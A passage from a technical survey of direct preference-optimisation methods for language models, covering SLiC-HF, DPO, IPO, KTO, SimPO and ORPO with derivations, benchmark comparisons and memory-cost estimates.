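They also tried an ordinary reward model in place of the ranking model. It picked the summary people preferred in 71.34% of validation comparisons, compared with 73.23% for the ranking model. The ranking model has an advantage here because it compares summaries side by side, as the raters did. SLiC-HF can use these pairwise comparisons directly, whereas PPO would need them converted into scores.

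### Results on TL;DR

Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of training their 770-million-parameter T5 model. The win rates below show how often the 11-billion-parameter ranking model ranked the T5 model's summary above the human reference summary.

| Training | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| More SFT on the preferred summaries in the human comparisons | 31.2 | 51.65% |
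| More SFT on the best of 8 samples, chosen by the reward model | 27.7 | 63.24% |
| More SFT on the best of 8 samples, chosen by the ranking model | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with the reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

Further SFT on the best of 8 samples used the same ranking model and the same kind of samples as the last row, but discarded the losing summaries. Training against the losing summaries as well added nearly 21 points. Some of that gain may be due to length, since the summaries grew by about ten words.

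The direct version had a more serious length problem. Its loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer, whereas sample-and-rank converged reliably. Zhao and colleagues suspect that summaries from other models caused the growth. They used the ranking model to choose a checkpoint from before the growth became extreme, so the 82.92% in the table depends on a ranking model even though the training did not.

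The main weakness of these figures is that the ranking model both selected the training pairs and scored the results. Any bias in its rankings would influence the summaries and then raise their scores. The lead of about 4 points over sample-and-rank with the reward model is especially open to this objection, because only one of the two policies learned from pairs that the ranking model selected.

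Liu and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they compared the full tournament with its first round alone, using DPO's loss and 8 samples per post. The later rounds raised the win rate by about 2 points as measured by the ranking model that had labelled the pairs, but only from 68.51% to 68.57% as measured by PaLM 2-L, a large Google model they prompted to act as an independent judge.

Human judgements support the overall result. Zhao and colleagues showed raters 100 posts, each with four summaries: the reference, one from the SFT model, one from that model after further SFT on its best samples, and one from SLiC-HF. Three raters judged each set, and the majority decided.

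| | Reference | SFT | SFT on best samples | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 13% | 5% | 5% | 73% |
| Average quality, out of 5 | 3.17 | 3.10 | 3.32 | 3.82 |
| Judged factual | 94.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 96.6% |

Random choice among four summaries would give each about 25%, so 73% is a large lead. Among summaries of similar length, SLiC-HF's also had higher average quality than the others. Its lead in factual accuracy is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to about five of roughly 300 individual judgements. Raters preferred SLiC-HF to Stiennon and colleagues' PPO summaries, by a wider margin when the ranking model had chosen the training pairs than when the reward model had.

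A larger policy helped far more than extra samples did. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, SFT had a win rate of 62.34% and SLiC-HF 96.10%, again according to the ranking model. Drawing 64 samples per post instead of 8 raised the small model's win rate only from 86.21% to 86.41%. The ranking model agreed with human raters on only about 73% of pairs, so the 96.10% doesn't mean that people would prefer the summaries that often.

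### How the loss relates to DPO's

Liu and colleagues showed that SLiC-HF and DPO resemble two standard ways of training a classifier, here one that predicts which response won. Let h be the preferred response's lead in log-likelihood, and let s be a scale. The two losses are

logistic, as in DPO: −log σ(s · h)

hinge, as in SLiC-HF: max(0, 1 − s · h)

The hinge loss reaches zero when h = 1/s, so 1/s serves as the margin δ. The logistic loss approaches zero but never reaches it.

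| s · h | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

A preference pair that the model already separates well still has a weak effect on training under DPO, but none under SLiC-HF. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) later placed both losses in a broader family built from convex functions.

The losses also differ in how they measure h. SLiC-HF uses the policy's log-likelihoods directly, while DPO subtracts the preferred response's lead under the reference model. In the earlier example, the preferred summary started with a log-likelihood of −42, against −40 for the dispreferred one, a difference of −2. With δ = 1, the SLiC-HF loss reaches zero only when this difference rises to +1. A hinge loss measured relative to the reference model would reach zero at −1, when the dispreferred summary is still more likely.

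This difference matters most when the responses differ in length. Because likelihood falls with length, a preferred response that is longer often starts with a much lower likelihood. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) argues that training on summed log-likelihoods in such cases inflates the probability of long sequences. That could explain part of the length growth in SLiC-HF's direct version, in addition to the mismatch with other models' summaries.

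To separate the two differences, Liu and colleagues trained 770-million-parameter T5 models with three losses: SLiC-HF's hinge, a hinge measured against the reference model, and DPO's logistic loss. They combined each loss with three sources of pairs: the human comparisons, samples from the SFT model, and their own method, statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO).

RSO is an attempt to draw pairs from a better policy before that policy exists. The policy that maximises the shared objective gives each response a probability proportional to its SFT probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward. RSO approximates samples from it by generating 64 responses with the SFT model and keeping 8, with a preference for high rewards. The ranking model supplies r by comparing each response with a baseline response. RSO then accepts a response with probability

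exp((r − r_max) / β)

where r_max is the highest reward among the responses still available. With β = 0.5, the setting Liu and colleagues used, RSO always accepts the best response. It accepts a response that scores 0.5 lower 37% of the time, and one that scores 2 lower only 2% of the time. As in the shared objective, a smaller β puts more trust in the scores. The ranking model then labels pairs of accepted responses for training.

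The table gives win rates with PaLM 2-L as judge, against the reference summaries for TL;DR and the preferred responses for HH.

| Dataset and source of pairs | SLiC-HF's hinge | Hinge with reference model | DPO's logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, human comparisons | 60.5% | 66.6% | 67.7% |
| TL;DR, SFT samples | 67.3% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| TL;DR, RSO | 69.3% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| HH, human comparisons | 15.7% | 22.9% | 24.0% |
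| HH, SFT samples | 30.7% | 36.0% | 39.6% |
| HH, RSO | 32.6% | 38.6% | 41.0% |

In every row, adding the reference model to the hinge loss helped more than switching from that loss to the logistic loss. With the human comparisons from TL;DR, for instance, adding the reference model added 6.1 points, while switching to the logistic loss added 1.1. Most of SLiC-HF's disadvantage in this experiment therefore came from using raw likelihoods.

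The experiment does not reproduce SLiC-HF exactly. Liu and colleagues dropped the regulariser and the tournament, which they considered minor changes, but their scale of 0.05 corresponds to a margin of 20 instead of 1. With this margin, the loss keeps pushing pairs apart long after the original loss would have stopped, which may have worsened the effects of raw likelihoods.

On the human comparisons from TL;DR, the 11-billion-parameter ranking model scored SLiC-HF's hinge loss at 86.9% and DPO at 84.4%, whereas PaLM 2-L ranked DPO higher. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking.

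They also asked people to choose among responses from the three sources of pairs, using the two losses that include a reference model. RSO won clearly on both datasets. With DPO's loss on TL;DR, raters chose RSO's summaries 48% of the time, against 21% for training on the human comparisons and 10% for SFT samples. On HH, SFT samples beat the human comparisons by 22% to 15%. The raters therefore did not confirm PaLM 2-L's small preference for SFT samples on TL;DR, so the case for sample-and-rank over direct training is weaker on that dataset than the automatic scores suggest. The raters showed no clear preference between the logistic and hinge losses.

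### Why DPO spread further

SLiC-HF came out shortly before DPO, but well-known models such as Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 used DPO or its variants. Lambert writes in his book chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that SLiC-HF did not catch on "due to a combination of luck and effectiveness".

The more reliable version of SLiC-HF needed a large ranking model and hundreds of thousands of samples, whereas DPO could start from existing preference pairs. DPO was also derived from the RLHF objective, while Liu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SLiC-HF, wrote that theoretical understanding of SLiC was lacking. *Cal-DPO* (2024), however, describes SLiC's independence from the Bradley-Terry model as a potential advantage.

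SLiC-HF's loss has two settings, δ and λ, while DPO's has only β. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites the need to tune both as a drawback. This may be a small burden in practice, since λ mattered little on TL;DR.

Later tests support Lambert's point about effectiveness. Meng and colleagues tuned SLiC-HF and DPO on four starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions. SLiC-HF trailed DPO in all four cases, by 2.7 to 13.4 points. It beat DPO in one case on Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions. These results appeared a year after both methods, so they can't be why developers first chose DPO.

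The same experiments again suggest that raw likelihoods are the weakness. SimPO uses a logistic loss on the average log-likelihood per token, with no reference model. It scored 21.5% on one Mistral model, where SLiC-HF scored 10.9%. When Meng and colleagues used the summed log-likelihood instead of the average, SimPO's score fell to 11.9% and its outputs became long and repetitive.

SLiC-HF's hinge loss is now found mainly in DPO software. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of the widely used TRL library, offers a "hinge" option that measures likelihoods relative to a reference model, with β as the reciprocal of the margin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this version SLiC-HF, although the original loss has no reference model. Results published under the name SLiC-HF may therefore come from either loss. Researchers still use SLiC as a baseline, for example in *Intrinsic Mutual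 Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), which lists the original settings δ and λ.

Wu and colleagues' method, RePO, returned to a hinge loss without a reference model, but averaged the log-likelihood over tokens and dropped the regulariser, so only the margin needed tuning. The share of pairs that no longer affected training rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400 as the model learned to separate them. RePO performed about as well as SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, where its win rates were 51.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 66.6% with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A hinge loss can evidently compete once it accounts for length, but the margin still needs careful tuning, because RePO's results got worse when it was too large.

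## Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its variants

Rafailov and colleagues turned the shared objective into a classification loss by expressing the reward in terms of the policy. Fitting the reward to preference pairs then trains the policy itself.

### Deriving the loss

For a prompt x, the shared objective is the average of

r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

over the responses the policy generates. The policy that maximises it is

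π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), which favours responses with high rewards. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Using the formula to replace r in the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so no policy does better than π*.

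Suppose a prompt had only three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it is hard to use directly, because for a real model Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. DPO avoids computing it. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

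r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. In the table, with β = 1, the log ratios of B and A are 0.67 and −0.33. They differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and makes the observed choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ as the preferred response and y⁻ as the dispreferred one, the loss on a pair is

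−log σ(β · h), where h = log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

This is the loss used to train the reward model in RLHF, with β times the log ratio in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. h is how much more strongly the model being trained favours the preferred response over the other than the reference model does.

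Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-likelihoods are as follows:

| | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −40 |
| Policy | −40 | −43 |
| Log ratio | +2 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | +0.2 | −0.3 |

The lead h is 5, the difference between the implicit rewards is 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. When training began, the policy was identical to the reference model, so h was 0 and the loss was 0.693. With δ = 1, SLiC-HF's ranking loss on this pair would already be zero.

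### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. Given the second assumption, Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward written as a log ratio can still represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can describe. Two rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and each group of such rewards contains exactly one that has DPO's form.

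The result also concerns the optimal policy, so it assumes that training minimises the loss and that the data are sufficient for that minimum to reflect people's preferences. In practice, a dataset often has only two responses per prompt, and the loss does not directly constrain the probabilities of any others, which is one reason the equivalence with RLHF can fail.

Ideally, the responses in the preference pairs come from the reference model. When they don't, as with the HH dataset, first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses makes it more likely to produce such responses, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the data.

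### The gradient

For each pair, DPO changes the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−β · h) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

The bracketed term raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The factor σ(−β · h) weights each pair. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.38 in the example above. If the implicit reward of the preferred response is lower than that of the other by 2, the factor is 0.88, and if it is higher by 3, the factor is 0.05. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

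Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters when they tried unlikelihood training, which raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. The resulting model's summaries of TL;DR posts were mostly the word "when" repeated dozens of times. A log-likelihood can fall without limit, so an unweighted loss keeps damaging the model long after it has learned to separate the pair.

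The weighting also makes DPO sensitive to labelling errors. If a rater chooses the wrong response by mistake, a good policy ranks the pair in the opposite order to the label, so DPO gives the pair a large weight.

### Running DPO

1. Make the reference model. Freeze a copy of the SFT model. The policy starts with the same weights, so a first loss other than 0.693 indicates a bug. Skipping SFT is risky. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, found that models trained with DPO alone rambled and invented whole conversations.
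2. Compute the log-likelihoods. Run both responses through both models and add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens, leaving out the prompt. The reference model never changes, so its values can be computed once and stored.
3. Choose β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for TL;DR. To bring the loss on a pair down to 0.05, h must reach about 30 at β = 0.1 but only 6 at β = 0.5, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.
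4. Choose the learning rate. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.000001, which they reached gradually over the first 150 steps, with 64 pairs per batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues give half that rate as the default for models with 8 billion parameters.
5. Choose the number of passes through the data. In experiments on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs for general chat, Ethayarajh and colleagues made one pass. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, made three in some of their DPO runs.
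6. Choose a checkpoint by judging responses to held-out prompts. The training loss is a poor guide, because it can keep falling after the responses start to get worse. Tang and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall during training with every loss they tried, and Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight late decline on HH.

### Does DPO need tuning?

Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO performs as well as PPO-based methods or better "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". They didn't search for the best β on TL;DR, and said their results might therefore understate what DPO can do. They still had to choose a β for TL;DR, since they used a different value there than elsewhere.

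Meng and colleagues found hyperparameter tuning crucial for every offline method they tested, including DPO. With one Mistral model, a smaller β improved win rates even though the policy drifted further from the reference model. Their explanation is that staying close to a weak reference model has little value. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that performance depended more on the learning rate than on any other setting. When the rate is too high, the implicit rewards of good and bad responses both fall, whereas ideally only those of bad responses would.

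Both findings are compatible with the original claim if it means that the defaults usually give a decent model. DPO has no value model, clipping range or sampling temperature to set during training, so there are fewer settings to get wrong than with PPO. But a developer who wants the best result should try several values of β and the learning rate, and beating DPO only at DPO's default settings is weak evidence that a new method is better.

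### The sentiment experiment

Nobody knows the true reward behind real preference data, so it is hard to tell how well an algorithm maximises the shared objective. Rafailov and colleagues therefore set up a task with a known reward. A model had to continue a film review from its first 2 to 8 tokens so that the review was positive, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tests DPO on GPT-2-large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on film reviews. The fine-tuned model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier labelled the six possible pairs for each opening, giving 150,000 preference pairs. The paper compares DPO with PPO, unlikelihood training and further SFT on the preferred responses. One version of PPO used a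 reward model trained on the pairs, and another used the classifier's score as its reward.

The 22 training runs included four values of β for DPO (0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5) and four target KL distances for PPO (3, 6, 9 and 12). Every 100 steps, the team measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL distance, even compared with PPO runs that had access to the true reward.

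That last result is the most informative because PPO with the true reward isn't affected by reward model errors, so it must have fallen short by optimising the objective less well. The experiment doesn't show whether this weakness is inherent in PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tuned one of their two PPO implementations, but Xu and colleagues later showed how much PPO's results can improve with larger batches and other changes.

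The conditions also suited DPO unusually well, because the pairs came from the model it was training, one consistent judge labelled them, and the responses were short. The experiment is good evidence that the derivation works in practice when its assumptions roughly hold. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, although the team also reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on TL;DR and HH.

### Four variants

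Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to DPO's loss. IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO are among the best known, and each removes something that DPO relies on.

| Method | Training data | Needs a reference model | Settings in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Yes | β |
| IPO | Preference pairs | Yes | β |
| KTO | Single responses labelled good or bad | Yes | β and two weights |
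| SimPO | Preference pairs | No | β and a margin γ |
| ORPO | Preference pairs, which also serve for SFT | No | Weight λ |

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with unanimous preferences. If raters always prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry model fits only with an infinite reward gap, so DPO can keep lowering its loss by pushing B's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues argued that a separate reward model provides some protection against this, which DPO gives up. IPO instead maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed policy, minus a KL penalty. That probability can't exceed 1, so unanimous raters no longer create an infinite incentive, and the method doesn't need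 the Bradley-Terry assumption. The resulting loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, which is the lead in the worked example. IPO's loss on that pair is therefore zero, and it would pull the policy back if h grew further. In a small simulated test described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), DPO overfitted and IPO did not. But *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that if the reference model favours the dispreferred response by more than the target, that response is still the more likely one when IPO's loss reaches zero.

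Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs. It learns from single responses that someone has marked good or bad, which are cheaper to collect, for example through a thumbs-up button. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory, the finding that people judge outcomes against a reference point and react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. The loss for a good response is

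w · [1 − σ(β · (log ratio − z))]

where z is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. For a bad response, the log ratio and z swap places. Making every response more likely in a crude way also raises z, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good ones. The weight w can differ between good and bad responses. With ten bad responses for every good one, the team recommends weighting each good response 10 to 15 times as heavily.

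KTO also treats outliers differently from DPO. The logistic function is flat at both ends, so an example with an extremely high or low log ratio hardly affects training. This protects the policy from mislabelled examples but may keep it from learning difficult ones. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO after SFT did about as well as DPO after SFT. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO outperformed DPO even with 90% of the good responses discarded.

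SimPO changes the reward so that it matches how a model generates text. DPO's implicit reward can rank a pair correctly even though the policy gives the dispreferred response a higher average log-likelihood per token. Meng and colleagues found this in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model had ordered correctly. SimPO uses that average, multiplied by β, as its reward, and adds a margin γ:

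−log σ(β · average log π(y⁺|x) − β · average log π(y⁻|x) − γ)

In the worked example, suppose the preferred response has 20 tokens and the other has 25. Their average log-probabilities per token are −2.00 and −1.72, so SimPO treats the pair as wrongly ordered, whereas DPO treats it as correctly ordered. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the SimPO loss is 1.75. In one Mistral setup, setting the margin γ to zero lowered the win rate from 21.5% to 16.8%, although too large a margin also made responses worse. Nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point, so Meng and colleagues relied on a low learning rate and varied data for that. They acknowledge that the model could in principle achieve a low loss while its responses degenerate. β and γ are also hard to choose, according to *ξ-DPO* (2026), which replaces them with a single threshold calculated from the data.

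Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) merges SFT and preference training into one stage. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred responses from HH and found that the likelihood of the dispreferred ones rose along with them. Both kinds of response are fluent dialogue, and the SFT loss contains no penalty for the worse kind. ORPO adds a mild one:

SFT loss − λ · log σ(log [odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻)])

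The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric average of the response's token probabilities. If p is 0.2 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the other, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the penalty before weighting is 0.37. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25, so the SFT loss dominates. Their Mistral model won 11.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 11.0% for Zephyr-β, which was trained from the same base model in separate SFT and DPO stages. The difference is well within the margin of error, so ORPO saved a stage without measurably improving the responses. Meng and colleagues got better results by running ORPO after SFT, which weakens the case for merging the stages.

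### One family of losses

The DPO and IPO losses look more similar when written as functions of z = β · h. Both, like SLiC-HF's loss, correspond to standard ways of training a classifier. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of wrong predictions, because that count is flat almost everywhere. Classifier training therefore uses a convex function f(z) that is high for wrong predictions, and Tang and colleagues showed that several direct methods differ only in which function they use.

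| Method | f(z) | Once z passes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | Keeps pushing, ever more weakly |
| SLiC, with a reference model and no SFT term | max(0, 1 − z) | Stops |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | Pulls back |

Other loss functions from the classification literature produce new methods. Tang and colleagues list the exponential loss used in AdaBoost, an older classification algorithm, and the Savage loss, which tolerates mislabelled data.

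The choice of loss function affects what the policy learns. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, training with the logistic loss makes the implicit reward match the true one, apart from a constant. With the squared loss, the implicit reward matches the probability that a response beats a typical alternative, whatever model the raters follow.

The function also determines how strongly the loss holds the policy near the reference model. Near the start of training, where z is close to zero,

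f(z) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · z + ½ f″(0) · z²

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the second term raises the preferred response relative to the other, and the third acts as the KL penalty. This approximation is lowest at z = 2 for DPO and at z = 1 for IPO as written in the table. The same β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model under IPO, so comparing the two methods at equal β is unfair. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero and instead restrains the policy by becoming flat at z = 1.

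The penalty in the third term depends only on responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in PPO depends on responses the policy generates. A low penalty on the dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a low KL divergence.

In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the variants reached similar trade-offs between quality and distance from the reference model, but often at different values of β. They also performed about equally well on a summarisation task after tuning. If this holds generally, the shape of the loss function matters less than choosing a suitable β for it.

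### Do the variants beat DPO?

Most papers that introduce a variant report that it beats DPO. Meng and colleagues made one of the more careful comparisons, because they tuned each method separately and reported its best result. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Before preference training, "Base" models had only been through SFT on open data, while "Instruct" models were already the developers' finished assistants.

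| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

DPO beat IPO, KTO and ORPO with all four models. These three comparisons are more convincing than SimPO's lead of 3.8 to 6.4 points, because Meng and colleagues developed SimPO and had no stake in the other methods. The order changed on the harder questions of Arena-Hard, where ORPO beat DPO with Mistral Instruct and IPO beat DPO with Llama 3 Base. For the Instruct models, a small ranking model rather than people labelled the pairs, so these results are better evidence about chat quality than about learning from human raters.

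The variants did better in a comparison on conversations. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) tested DPO, SimPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO on preference pairs for emotional-support dialogue. The researchers kept the general training settings the same and adjusted only those specific to each loss. For KTO, they split the pairs into single labelled responses. All five methods worked, and some scored higher than DPO. The comparison supplemented a paper about the dataset, so the researchers had little reason to favour any of the losses.

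*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced a loss called EXPO and compared it with KTO and SimPO on HH. EXPO performed best, but as with SimPO, this result comes from the paper that introduced the method. The paper argues that KTO and SimPO had an advantage because they have more settings to tune, while EXPO has only one.

The largest controlled test of the variants, Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), ran every method in the same software with the same data and optimiser, so that the methods differed mainly in their loss. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on preference pairs made from their own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy on 1,319 held-out problems.

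Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with DPO and five times with each of 19 variants. DPO averaged 49.8%, and most variants were within about four points of it. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant amount, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

This doesn't show that the variants are equivalent. Comparing 19 variants with DPO makes chance wins more likely, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO with a p-value of 0.013, which would have counted as significant in a single comparison. With only five runs per method and scores that varied by about two points between DPO runs, the test could easily miss a real gain of that size. The runs also may not have been fully independent, because a software bug gave repeated runs the same data order. For 12 of the 20 methods, every run ended with the same training loss.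 After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods three times each at 1.5 billion parameters and confirmed SimPO's deficit.

The ranking changed with model size. The table shows accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters after the fix, and at 7 billion parameters under strict and flexible scoring. Strict scoring requires the expected answer format, while flexible scoring accepts others.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
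|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO went from worst to best under strict scoring, but under flexible scoring it trailed DPO by 4 points at 7 billion parameters, so much of its apparent advantage comes from formatting. Li notes this but still recommends SimPO at that size, which seems too strong a conclusion from these numbers.

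SimPO's settings make its results harder to interpret. Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5. With Li's values, the preferred response's average log-likelihood per token must exceed the rejected response's by 5 to meet the margin, so its tokens must be about 150 times as likely on average. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a difference of 0.5 is enough. The unusual settings may explain part of SimPO's poor result on the small model, but they don't explain why it did so much better on the large model with the same settings.

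Mathematics also differs from the usual tasks for preference training in that an answer to a GSM8K problem is either right or wrong. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT on correct solutions beat all four preference methods in the table. The differences nearly disappeared on tests the models had not been trained for. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the scores of five methods, including one that used reinforcement learning, were within 0.54 points of each other.

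Li used a single model family and no human judgements. At 7 billion parameters, Li froze the original model and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Adapters and full training gave similar results at 3 billion parameters, so the adapters probably don't explain the change in ranking. However, Li didn't test full training at the larger size.

For ordinary preference pairs, plain DPO with a tuned β and learning rate is a sensible first choice. KTO has the clearest separate use, because it can learn from individual responses labelled good or bad, which DPO can't use. SimPO is worth testing on chat tasks with a model of the size a developer plans to deploy, since results from a smaller model may not carry over.

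## Memory, compute and engineering cost

Direct preference losses need about half as much memory as PPO when all the networks are the same size. They usually cut running time by a larger share, but the amount varies widely with the length of the sampled responses.

### The count in the SLiC-HF paper

Zhao and colleagues compared the requirements of SLiC-HF with those of Stiennon and colleagues' PPO runs. In the table, p is the number of parameters in the policy.

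| | PPO | SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | SLiC-HF, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra networks | Reward, value and reference models | Ranking model | None |
| Responses sampled | 1 million | 800,000 | None |
| Weights in memory during training | 4p | p | p |
| Parameters updated per step | 2p | p | p |
| Parallel sampling | Within each batch | Across the whole training set | Not needed |

These are counts, reported without timings. The team considered PPO hard to implement and tune correctly, so it compared SLiC-HF's summaries with ones that Stiennon and colleagues had already produced.

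PPO and sample-and-rank generate roughly the same amount of text. (Eight summaries for each of 117,000 posts would be about 936,000, so the paper's 800,000 is closer to the number of tournament matches.) But PPO updates the policy after every batch of 512, so generating a million responses takes nearly 2,000 rounds, each of which must wait for the previous update. SLiC-HF draws all its samples from the SFT model, which doesn't change, so a developer can split the work across all available GPUs. The eight summaries of a post can also share one encoding of that post, which saves much computation when the post is much longer than its summary.

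### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

The ratio of 4p to p counts only the weights, and a network in training needs far more memory than a frozen one. In a common setup with the Adam optimiser, each parameter in training takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its weight. With 8 billion parameters, a network in training therefore needs 128 GB and a frozen one 16 GB.

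| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy and value model, 256 GB | Reward and reference models, 32 GB | 288 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO with a KL penalty | Policy, 128 GB | Reward and reference models, 32 GB | 160 GB |
| DPO | Policy, 128 GB | Reference model, 16 GB | 144 GB |
| SLiC-HF, or DPO with stored reference log-likelihoods | Policy, 128 GB | None | 128 GB |

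PPO needs 2 to 2.25 times as much memory as direct methods such as DPO. It requires at least four 80 GB GPUs, and the direct methods require at least two. Most of the difference comes from PPO's value model. RLOO and GRPO don't use one, so they need only slightly more memory than DPO.

The calculation assumes that the value and reward models are as large as the policy, as they were in Stiennon and colleagues' runs. If each had 1 billion parameters instead, PPO would need about 162 GB. Some developers use a reward model larger than the policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, whose frozen weights alone take 140 GB. The totals exclude the working memory that PPO needs for generating text, and activations, which are the intermediate results that training keeps for computing gradients.

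Adapters reduce every total because the original weights stay frozen. Adapters that add 1% to the parameter count take 1.3 GB of training memory. With adapters of this size, DPO needs about 17 GB, since the policy can serve as the reference model when its adapters are switched off. PPO needs about 51 GB if the value and reward models each have their own frozen weights. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, combined adapters with 8-bit weights and trained each PPO policy on two GPUs in about 16 hours.

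### Why sampling takes so long

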